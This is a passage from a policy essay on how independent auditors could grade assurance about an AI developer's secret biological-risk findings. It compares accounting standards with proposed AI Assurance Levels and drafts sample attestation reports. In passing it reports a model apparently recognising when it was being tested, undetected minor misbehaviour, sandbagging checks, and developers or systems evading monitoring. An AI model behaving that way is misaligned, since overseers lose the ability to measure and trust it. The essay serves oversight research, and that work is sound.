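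The new body could improve on the PCAOB in some ways. With only a few AI-bio attestations a year, it could inspect every one and avoid unrepresentative samples. Its staff could hold security clearances and compare V's file with D's original records, whereas the PCAOB has no direct access to a company's books. It could also publish how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many remained in the final report. Publishing these counts would disclose nothing about biology, and had the PCAOB done so, it would have resolved much of the suspicion about the 2025 results.

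The inspector's independence would be harder to secure. A government that can approve its standards may also be able to weaken them, and developers would lobby for lighter inspections. Protected funding and fixed terms for its leaders would help, but the recent turnover at the PCAOB suggests a determined administration can change an inspector's direction fairly quickly.

### Finding people who can do the work

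V's team needs to know biology, AI testing and assurance. A biologist may recognize a dangerous answer without knowing whether a better prompt would have produced a more dangerous one. An AI tester may get that answer out of M without being able to judge how dangerous it is. Neither is likely to know how to sample records, test D's controls, or recognize when a missing document rules out a clean conclusion.

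The IAASB requires the partner who signs to understand the subject well enough to accept responsibility for the conclusion. The partner may use experts, such as biologists, but remains just as responsible, and must assess their competence and objectivity, understand their field sufficiently, and decide whether their work is adequate rather than simply repeat what they said.

Independence rules further shrink the pool of experts. Developers already hire biosecurity specialists to write test questions, grade answers and advise on safeguards. If V employed the same people to check D's finding, they might be reviewing their own work. SecureBio, for example, designed a biology test that OpenAI has used, so SecureBio would be an awkward choice to judge whether that test was good enough. Waiting periods between jobs would protect independence but take experts out of the pool for a time.

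Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia when no single organization has all the expertise needed. An accounting firm could sign the report and hire a biosecurity group and an AI testing group as its experts. This arrangement would provide a licensed signatory, a code of ethics and a quality-control system from the start. But the PCAOB wouldn't inspect the work, because it inspects only auditors of listed companies and brokers. Another accounting firm might inspect it under the American profession's peer-review program, if D would let any such firm read the file.

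## Has anyone graded assurance about frontier AI?

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs): limited, moderate, high and very high. An auditor would state a level with every conclusion, so that readers know how far to rely on the conclusion and which kinds of error the auditor couldn't rule out.

An accountant's level of assurance describes the checking behind one claim, such as "M does not cross T", while an AAL describes an audit of a company. Brundage and colleagues chose this broader scope because an auditor can be right about the part it examined and wrong about the company's overall risk, which they call an "abstraction error". For example, V might correctly find that M is below T while D's staff use a more capable model that V never saw. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that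 it has no plans to release. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, speculates that it could be a specialized tool or too dangerous to release. A finding about Anthropic's released models wouldn't show which is true.

V can make the same kind of error if D loosens a filter after the audit, or if components that are safe separately are unsafe when combined. D might also guard its product well but leave the model's files open to theft.

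### From a few weeks to permanent monitoring

At AAL-1 (limited), V spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one of D's systems. V queries several versions of the model through D's interface, with the safety filters on and off, and can read the model's written reasoning. D supplies written representations, an organization chart and a little other private information. V runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes some attempts to bypass the safeguards, and interviews key staff, but accepts most of what D tells it without checking.

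AAL-2 (moderate) takes months or longer. V sees samples of D's training and testing logs, records of how D used its computing power, and unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. V repeats a sample of D's tests, looks for sandbagging, and checks that the model it tested is the one D deployed. V bases its conclusions mainly on this direct evidence.

At AAL-3 (high), the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine anything in the company, including the internal workings of every model. V follows decisions about training and release as D makes them. Somebody other than D has to pay, and an oversight body can inspect V's own work.

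AAL-4 (very high) is for readers who think D may be cheating and has plenty of money and skill to do it. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, look for tampering in D's logs, and take apart samples of its hardware to check for alterations. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
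|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V can find** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas V examines | Most concealment, and major training runs that D didn't disclose | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **V can miss** | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with V's monitoring | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |
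| **Example conclusion** | V found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | V reproduced D's capability tests, and D followed its release procedure | D has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | D kept to agreed limits on further training, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
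| **Ready, as judged in January 2026** | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as very uncertain, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on major investment beginning soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A recent problem at Anthropic shows how AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ in practice. According to The Next Web, Anthropic uses classifiers (automatic filters) to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

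An AAL-1 auditor who tested the public product would probably have found the classifiers working as documented. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 can't detect gaps between documentation and practice. An AAL-2 auditor could have found the problem, but only if it had looked at those platforms.

### Did AAL-2 arrive by mid-2026?

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors found secure ways to share secrets and standardized their methods. Access has improved. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier similar engagements. But METR describes a process with "no established template", so methods were still far from standardized. METR tentatively plans to repeat the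 exercise in late 2026.

Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* introduces an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. The institute planned some pilot audits but doesn't mainly intend to become an auditor, so other organizations will have to do most of the auditing.

The September promises to embed evaluators inside AI companies could give them much more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, describes such evaluators as having "employee-like access" to internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to escalate problems. This resembles AAL-3 in duration, but AAL-3 also requires funding from someone other than the developer and full access to the models.

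GovAI suggests starting with at least three areas: how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Biology isn't one of the three, so a developer could follow this advice and still have no outsider examining its biological findings.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with assessors, and that nobody had decided how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them, or whom they would report to. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, V's interviews will be much less useful if D's staff are afraid to speak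 to V.

None of this clearly amounts to AAL-2, and the companies haven't promised any particular level. In September's White House accord, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Either one will do under that wording, so an evaluator can satisfy it by running tests and handing over the scores, without signing a conclusion at any level of assurance.

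### "Moderate" doesn't mean "reasonable"

Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' word "limited" for AAL-1 but call none of their levels "reasonable". In their glossary, they equate reasonable assurance with AAL-2, which would put AAL-3 and AAL-4 above the highest level of assurance accountants offer.

The match between AAL-2 and reasonable assurance is doubtful because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement can be deliberate, so a practitioner who gives reasonable assurance has to reduce the risk of missing a lie as well as an honest mistake. AAL-3 is closer to reasonable assurance in this respect. The word "moderate" could also mislead, because some commenters on the IAASB's 2011 draft wanted to use it for limited assurance. An accountant could therefore read a "moderate assurance" report on D as giving limited assurance,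 when Brundage and colleagues meant the higher level.

The levels also differ more fundamentally in what they measure. Under ISAE 3000, the level indicates how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains. V and D settle what V will examine as a separate matter, and V's team must be equally independent for limited and reasonable assurance. A higher AAL means more work, a broader audit, greater resistance to deception and stricter independence rules.

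This makes it hard to grade deep work on a narrow claim. Suppose V spends six months on D's biological finding, reads every transcript, has unrestricted access to M, and reaches reasonable assurance. V can't call this AAL-3, because it looked at only one model. Another auditor could spend two years inside D, qualify for AAL-3, and give biology only three weeks. Someone who wants to know whether M crosses T should prefer V's report, but the other report would have the higher AAL.

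The AALs work better for someone who wants to know whether D as a whole is managing its risks, because D couldn't reach AAL-3 by having one table checked. They also limit how much the work behind a label can vary, since AAL-1 typically takes weeks and comes with a list of the access V should have.

Most usefully, Brundage and colleagues list what an auditor at each level could miss. The IAASB provides no such list for its two levels, but V could add one to an accounting-style report without adopting the rest of their scheme.

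### No model for a biological safety claim

The example conclusion for AAL-1 is in negative form ("we found no evidence that..."), like a limited assurance conclusion. The examples for the higher levels are in positive form. The AAL-1 example isn't quite what the IAASB would ask for, because it doesn't name the criteria for "reliably" helping with an attack.

However, the examples are different conclusions, not stronger versions of the same one. The AAL-1 example is about what a system can do. The AAL-2 example is about whether D ran its tests and followed its own procedure, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are about training runs and compliance with agreed limits. None is a positive conclusion that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, which is what V would need for "M does not cross T".

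The lists of blind spots have a related gap. Brundage and colleagues include abilities that only sophisticated prompting can reveal among the things V can miss at AAL-1, but leave them off the lists for the higher levels. An AAL-2 auditor should find more of these abilities because it has more time and does more targeted testing. It still can't find an ability that nobody knows how to reveal, so this blind spot should be on the list at every level.

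### Criticism of AI audits

Most published criticism relevant to the AALs is about AI auditing in general. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as their scope grows from a model to a system to several interacting systems, because each step adds new sources of variation. This is awkward for the AALs, in which confidence is supposed to increase as the scope widens. Brundage and colleagues give the auditor more time and access at each level, but some of that extra effort will only offset the difficulty of evaluating a wider scope. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, also speaking to NPR, doubted that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested.

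Manheim, Martin and colleagues argued in 2025, before the AALs existed, that audits and standards led by the AI industry lack credibility. Brundage and colleagues address this only in part, by proposing that developers not pay their auditors at AAL-3 and above. They would still let developers pay at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels they expected anyone to reach in 2026.

The name "AI Assurance Level" (AAL) could also cause minor confusion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that someone else had already used it with a very different meaning, and that "AAL" can stand for Authenticator Assurance Level, which grades the security of logins. A claim that a product "meets AAL-2" could therefore refer to login security rather than an audit.

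### METR agrees, with reservations

Evaluators have been reviewing developers' risk findings even though no scale for grading assurance is settled. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe, and METR agreed. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the redactions hide anything that would change readers' minds, which is helpful when a finding is withheld.

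In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The review's conclusion begins "Overall, we agree with Anthropic" and again describes the risk as very low but not negligible. This is a positive conclusion about the risk itself, but it doesn't name a level of assurance.

An accountant would expect a positive conclusion to mean reasonable assurance, but METR's reservations suggest something weaker. METR thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experimentation. It also suspected that the model could sometimes tell when it was being tested, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR sensibly took this as a sign that similar behavior might have gone undetected. A practitioner with those doubts would ordinarily have to do more work before giving reasonable assurance, so METR used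 the wording of reasonable assurance with evidence closer to what limited assurance requires.

In the full review, METR (2026) also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. V won't have this evidence if D wants an attestation on release day. The evidence would also count for less in biology, because someone who used M to develop a weapon would try to hide it and might need much longer than a few weeks.

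### The right conclusion from the wrong evidence

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found the written case inadequate but agreed with the claim (METR, 2026).

Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, its questions were coarse and its framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More broadly, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic on this evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating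 one.

In METR's case, an accountant would give two conclusions, an adverse one on whether the report supports its claim and a favorable one on whether the claim is true. Auditors of large US listed companies already do something similar, giving one opinion on a company's accounts and another on the controls behind them. A company can have accurate accounts despite poor controls, perhaps because the auditor caught the errors in time. From two conclusions on a withheld finding, the public would learn both whether D is right about M and whether it can trust D's methods next time.

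METR also found a good way to keep corrections visible. Because Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR wrote an updated review, but it also published its review of the original report and recommended that readers use that earlier review. Readers could see what METR had objected to before Anthropic revised anything. Even in the updated review, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

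None of these METR reviews was about biological weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers novel chemical and biological weapons in a separate chapter, outside the section that METR examined in May. The statement "METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report" would therefore be true, but a reader could easily think the review covered the biological finding.

### Biological tests without an assurance conclusion

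SecureBio's reports are about biology, but they mostly contain measurements. SecureBio (2026) tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. On SecureBio's question-based tests, GPT-5.5 was among the best models and outscored all the human experts. It also did well on tasks that required a series of actions, though SecureBio considered those results less conclusive.

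These are direct measurements without an assurance conclusion, so someone still has to explain to the reader what they mean for a threshold. One week is also less time than even AAL-1 normally takes.

SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with no filters and no trained tendency to refuse. On one biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent.

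SecureBio says it reported results for a version that "was stated to be" the launch candidate, indicating that it relied on OpenAI's word about which model it had. An AAL-2 auditor would try to verify that the tested and deployed models match by comparing their statistical signatures.

SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, to keep its assessments independent and transparent. It has also published reports separately from the developers. It could keep these principles and state the level of assurance whenever it gives a conclusion on a developer's finding.

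### What accountants have signed

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives reasonable assurance on controls such as those that protect customers' data. Even a clean SOC 2 report does not cover whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are more closely related to AI. The act has rules for recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos to show each user, so accountants who audit a platform have to reach conclusions about how it runs an AI system. For example, they check whether the platform explains the main factors behind its recommendations, but they don't have to measure what the system can do.

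In both cases, the accountants work from published criteria. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, wrote a paper with EY and the International Federation of Accountants that stresses the value of recognized standards or criteria in AI assessments. On that basis, an accounting firm would find it much easier to report on whether D's system card meets STREAM's checklist than on whether M crosses T.

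A more pessimistic opinion article in Accounting Today argues that the foundations of AI systems are so secret that an auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. That is too sweeping, because whether the auditor's scope is limited depends on the claim and on what the developer is willing to show. For example, METR has seen unredacted drafts, and SecureBio has tested a model without its refusals.

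## What would a graded attestation about a withheld biological finding say?

Suppose D publishes threshold T and a rule that a model crosses T if it reaches the pass mark on at least four of twelve tests. In June, D runs the tests on version 3 of M with its safeguards off, and M reaches the mark on two. D announces that M does not cross T and keeps the questions and M's answers secret. V then examines the evidence and writes a public statement. The statements and figures below are fictional.

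### Four statements about a safety claim

If V has done enough work for reasonable assurance, it could write:

> In our opinion, D's statement that version 3 of M did not cross threshold T in June is fairly stated, in all material respects, under D's published rule. We reran six of the twelve tests and traced every test in D's computing logs to its report. We give no opinion on later versions of M.

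The version and date matter because D's announcement has neither, and a reader could take "M does not cross T" as a promise about every future update. The IAASB suggests that a report may need to warn readers when a past result might not hold in later periods.

For limited assurance, V could write:

> D states that version 3 of M did not cross threshold T in June. We interviewed D's staff, compared the model with D's previous one and regraded 60 answers, but we did not rerun any tests. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that D's statement is materially misstated. Our assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

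V begins the sentence by describing how much checking it did, so that anyone who quotes the sentence is likely to include that description. Most journalists would probably leave it out if it came in a later paragraph.

Now suppose V was aiming for reasonable assurance, but D refused to show it M's answers on one test that D says M failed. V could give a qualified opinion on D's full report:

> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the matter described below, D's report on its June tests of M is fairly stated, in all material respects. D did not let us see M's answers on one of the twelve tests. Even if M reached the pass mark on that test, its total would be three passes, below the threshold of four.

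The last sentence explains why V didn't have to disclaim. If D had withheld the answers from two tests that it says M failed, M's true total could be four, and V couldn't tell which side of T that total was on. V can publish this reasoning safely because it depends only on the public rule and a count of tests.

If D hired V only for agreed-upon procedures, V could write:

> D asked us to carry out three procedures. We compared the scores in D's report with its records, and all twelve matched. We reran 50 questions, and M's answers earned the same grade on 47. We counted the test runs in D's computing logs for June and found 14, while D's report lists 12. We give no conclusion on whether M crosses T.

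The two extra runs may have crashed before producing a score. But if M reached the mark on both and D left them out, M's total would be four and D's finding would be false. In an assurance engagement, V would have to find out what happened. Here V has done what D asked, so the reader has reason to worry about the extra runs but can't tell what happened in them.

The IAASB tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in a report like this. That rule binds V but not D's press office, so V should also make D agree not to call the work an "independent review".

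### The trap in a danger claim

Suppose M had instead reached the mark on five tests, and D announced that M crosses T. With the standard wording, V's limited assurance conclusion would be:

> Based on the procedures described in this report and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that D's statement that version 3 of M crossed threshold T in June is materially misstated.

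V uses "nothing has come to our attention" to mean that it found no reason to doubt D's report of danger. A hurried reader could think V examined M and found no sign of danger, because the phrase sounds like good news. This mistake becomes more likely once readers have seen the phrase in several attestations of safety claims, where it does support good news.

V can avoid the trap without changing the level of assurance. One of the IAASB's sample conclusions for limited assurance refers to "material amendments" and doesn't use the word "nothing". V could adapt it:

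> D reports that M crossed threshold T, which means M may be dangerous. Based on the procedures performed and the evidence obtained, we are not aware of any material amendments D needs to make to that finding. Our conclusion does not mean that M is safe.

The formal conclusion has its own paragraph because the IAASB requires V to separate it from explanations. Quoting only the middle paragraph can still mislead people, but the words "that finding" at least refer readers back to the warning.

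### Three claims inside "M does not cross T"

Readers can take D's announcement to mean three different things:

- **The testing claim:** D ran the tests and reported the results as it describes.
- **The threshold claim:** those results support D's judgment that M is below T.
- **The inability claim:** M cannot provide the help that T describes.

D may intend only the testing and threshold claims, but most people care about the inability claim. General descriptions of outside testing often don't distinguish these claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, writes that third-party assessments can "confirm evaluations or claims" about important safety capabilities. Confirming that D ran an evaluation properly shows much less than confirming that M lacks an ability.

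Because the IAASB allows a different level of assurance for each aspect of a claim, V can grade the three separately.

| Claim | What V can check | What could still be wrong | Level V could give today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Records, grades, logs and reruns | D ran a test outside the logs V saw | Reasonable |
| Threshold | The published rule, the uncertainty in the scores, and how well the tests fit T | The tests measure the wrong skill or draw out too little of M's ability | Usually limited |
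| Inability | What skilled testers tried without success | M has an ability that nobody has drawn out yet | None |

Checking the testing claim is closest to what auditors already do, since V compares a report with the records behind it. V would need M itself, the transcripts and the computing logs. If V expects to see only some of the logs, it could divide the claim again before starting, and plan for reasonable assurance that D reported the twelve listed tests accurately but only limited assurance that D ran no others.

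The threshold claim is harder because an accurate score may not support D's judgment. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval allows for chance in which questions were on the test. Suppose the threshold on one of D's tests is 80% and M answers 78 of 100 questions correctly. A standard calculation gives an interval of about 69% to 85%. V could give reasonable assurance that M scored 78%, but neither V nor D would know whether M would stay below 80% on another set of equally hard questions. M would have to score 72% or less for the whole interval to fall below the threshold. D should therefore specify in its rule whether the threshold applies to the score or to the top of the interval.

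V also has to ask whether the tests measure the right thing. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises outside evaluators to record whether a test measures an ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts a real-world outcome. It also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test skills that a computer can score easily instead of the ones they care about.

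V can check whether D considered these problems, but V has no standard for how closely the tests must match the threshold, so V could usually offer at most limited assurance on the threshold claim. Reasonable assurance would become realistic if D's public rule also set a minimum effort for drawing out M's abilities, such as how many specialists must try and for how long. If T is only a vague sentence, V can't give assurance at either level.

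### Why the inability claim may bear no level

Even limited assurance that M cannot provide the help in question requires a subject that V can measure consistently. The IAASB states that a subject unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, and it says the same about criteria.

"Cannot" covers every prompt, every tool and every user, including people much more skilled or persistent than V's testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that weak elicitation can make tests seriously underestimate a model's abilities. The claim also covers tools that don't exist yet but that someone may later connect to M.

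A very weak model might be an exception. If M fails easy biology questions whatever anyone tries, V could be fairly sure that M can't replace a leading specialist. But developers seek attestations for their most capable models, where the answer is in doubt. For those, V can replace the claim of inability with a record of what happened, such as "twelve specialists tried for six weeks and did not get M to provide this help". V could give reasonable assurance on this testing claim.

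A danger claim is easier to support at this point, because a demonstration can show that M *can* help. A high test score may not translate into real help, so the best evidence would come from a human uplift study, which compares people working with and without M.

V should not combine the three results into one grade. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a report format with four ratings, the lowest meaning that the assessor had inadequate access. The overall rating cannot exceed the lowest rating for any stage of the system's life, which stops a developer from using good ratings at some stages to hide a bad one. But for D's finding, this rule would always give "no assurance", because no capable model can receive a level on the inability claim. The public would then not learn that V had checked the tests thoroughly.

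V must also not omit the inability claim. When a practitioner reports on only part of a subject, the IAASB suggests considering whether that part meets users' needs and whether the company is leaving out something more important with a worse result. It also suggests considering why the company wants to exclude a part and whether the company intends to misuse the practitioner's name. If V reported only on the testing claim, D could advertise its biological finding as "independently assured". Printing "no assurance" next to the inability claim makes such advertising harder.

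### What a usable statement contains

An attestation needs more than a conclusion and a level of assurance. The table lists eight fields, with what readers would learn from each and what an attacker might learn.

| Field | What readers gain | Hazard it might add |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and test date | They can see whether V examined the model they use | Little for a safety claim, but for a danger claim it identifies a model worth stealing or misusing |
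| Public criterion | They know what standard D applied | A very detailed threshold could list the skills an attacker needs |
| Level for each claim | They see where V's confidence stops | An unusually low level could point to a weakness |
| Access | They can judge whether V was able to find a problem | It could reveal where D keeps an unguarded version of M and who can use it |
| Reliance on D's word | They learn which errors V could not have caught | It shows a dishonest employee where V didn't look |
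| Procedures in general terms | They can distinguish three days of interviews from two months of testing | Topics and successful prompts would help an attacker |
| Contrasting sentence | They learn that another level exists | None |
| Conditions that end validity | They know when to stop relying on V | A sudden withdrawal could signal that someone has found a way around M's safeguards |

The version field needs more than the model's name, because D may update M without renaming it. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical protocols for AI governance, proposes tying version identifiers and test results to digital fingerprints signed by the developer or an accredited third party. The fingerprint reveals nothing about biology, but it doesn't show that the original record was accurate. *Position* treats the fingerprint as a minimum on which audits can build.

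To describe its access, V can write "we tested M without its safeguards" and leave out the location, the account names and the security arrangements. That sentence gives readers most of what they need.

A developer may want to remove the field for reliance on D's word more than any other. The IAASB's list of required contents has no separate place for facts that V accepted without checking. V should add one, because a reader could otherwise assume that V verified everything in the report. A short list is usually enough, with entries such as "D told us that this is the version it released, and we did not check".

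For procedures, ISED suggests that evaluators who keep their test questions secret explain how they created and checked them, perhaps with made-up examples. It adds that the developer may need details of weaknesses to fix them. V can therefore give D a successful prompt through a secure channel and say publicly only that it tried to overcome M's refusals.

The accounting rules offer little help in deciding when an attestation should expire. Under the IAASB's standard, V must respond appropriately if it later learns something that might have changed its report, but it has no duty to keep checking. That suits a report on last year's emissions, which don't change, better than one on a model that D may retrain next month. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification state the conditions it depends on, including the model version, safety settings and deployment method, and that it lapse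 automatically after a material change. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in ability should trigger a new assessment.

V's statement could expire on a fixed date, or earlier if D retrains M, gives it new tools or changes T. It should also expire if someone finds a better way to draw out the abilities of similar models, since this would undermine D's tests even if M stayed the same. To avoid alerting attackers, V could mark every expired statement "no longer current" and give the reason only to D and the government. Most statements would expire because of routine updates, so one more expiry would attract little attention. V shouldn't leave an outdated statement in place to protect the secret, because customers would keep relying on it.

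ISED would also have evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, so V should state who paid it and whether it has done other work for D. Disclosing these facts adds no biological hazard.

### A complete example

With these fields, V's statement about D's safety claim might read:

> This independent assurance report covers D's statement that version 3 of model M did not cross threshold T in June. D has published T and the rule for applying it, but the questions and M's answers are secret because they could help someone cause harm. We give **reasonable assurance** that D ran and reported the tests as described. In our opinion, D's description of its twelve tests and their results is fairly stated, in all material respects. We give **limited assurance** on whether the results support D's judgment about T. Based on the procedures below and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention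 that causes us to believe that D misapplied its published rule in any material respect. Limited assurance involves less work than reasonable assurance, and the assurance is substantially lower. We give **no assurance** on whether M could help someone build a biological weapon, which current tests cannot rule out. Over ten weeks, we reran six tests without M's safeguards, regraded 300 answers and traced D's computing logs to its report. To check D's judgment about T, we interviewed its experts and read their reasoning, but did not design new tests. We took D's word that its logs were complete and that it released the version we tested. This report expires on December 31, or earlier if D retrains M, gives it new tools or changes T, or if better testing methods appear. D paid for this work, and we have done no other work for D.

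A formal report would also need an addressee, a signature, a description of each party's responsibilities, and statements about ethics and quality control. V could put these on a second page so that the three answers are easy to find.

V should write the public version itself. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the company could publish a summary and the auditor could attest that it is fair. That protects secrets just as well, but it lets D choose what to emphasize. D could put the reasonable assurance in the first sentence and the missing assurance in the last, and V might struggle to call the result unfair.

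### Is limited assurance worth having when a mistake could be catastrophic?

The best argument against V's limited assurance comes from the standard that defines it. The IAASB allows that in some cases only reasonable assurance is meaningful. If biological weapons are one of those cases, V should never have taken a limited assurance job, however carefully it worded the report.

Limited assurance could also do harm. A regulator who would have kept strict safeguards on M might relax them after seeing V's name. D might buy three weeks of checking and never pay for the ten weeks that reasonable assurance would take.

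A defender of limited assurance can reply that people will make decisions about M anyway. Without a graded statement, they may have only D's word or a claim that independent experts agreed. If V has done three weeks of work, saying so is better than letting readers assume ten. This reply is convincing when the alternative is an ungraded statement based on the same work. V catches the same errors either way, and the label gives careful readers more information with almost no downside. The experiments with investors suggest that many readers may not notice the level, but they would know even less without it.

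The comparison with no statement at all is less clear. If limited assurance catches half of the 300 wrong claims in the earlier example of 1,000 safety claims, people who would have trusted D's word now trust 150 wrong claims instead of 300. But people who would have stayed cautious, and who treat V's clean report as an all-clear, now trust 150 instead of none.

Let *q* be the share of readers who would have trusted D anyway, and *r* the share of the cautious readers whom V's report wrongly reassures. V's report reduces misplaced trust overall if:

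> *r* < *q* / (1 − *q*)

If 20% of readers would have trusted D, the report helps as long as it wrongly reassures fewer than 25% of the others. If more than half would have trusted D, it helps however the others react. If V does less work and catches only a fifth of the wrong claims, the 25% limit falls to about 6%, so a very light check is hard to justify even with an honest label.

The formula counts every reader equally, but a regulator's mistake could matter more than the mistakes of a thousand customers. Suppose a regulator will relax its safeguards only if the chance that D is wrong is below 10%. In the earlier example, that chance was 17.6% after a clean limited assurance report and 6.7% after a clean reasonable assurance report. The regulator should therefore keep its safeguards after the limited assurance report, and that report can do harm only if the regulator misreads it. But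 when a fifth of errors were undetectable by any test, reasonable assurance still left a 12.5% chance of error, so the objection to limited assurance applies partly to reasonable assurance too.

Limited assurance on D's whole statement is still not enough for a regulator to decide whether to release M. Limited assurance on the threshold claim alone is easier to defend, provided that V prints "no assurance" next to the inability claim and users keep their other precautions. V could add, "This report is not a sufficient reason to release M or weaken its safeguards." If D insists on removing that sentence, V should decline the job, because D's insistence shows that it plans to use the report to justify one of those steps.

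V should also explain why it gave only limited assurance. If no accepted method would have supported a higher level, the limited report provides the most assurance available, but if D had the time and money for reasonable assurance and chose the cheaper work, it may have replaced a stronger report.

The objection is much weaker for a danger claim. If V wrongly endorses D's report that M crosses T, D pays for safeguards it didn't need and some researchers lose access to a useful model. These harms are real but not catastrophic, and further testing can correct the mistake. Limited assurance is therefore enough to justify keeping M's safeguards in place while V does the work needed to reach a firmer conclusion.
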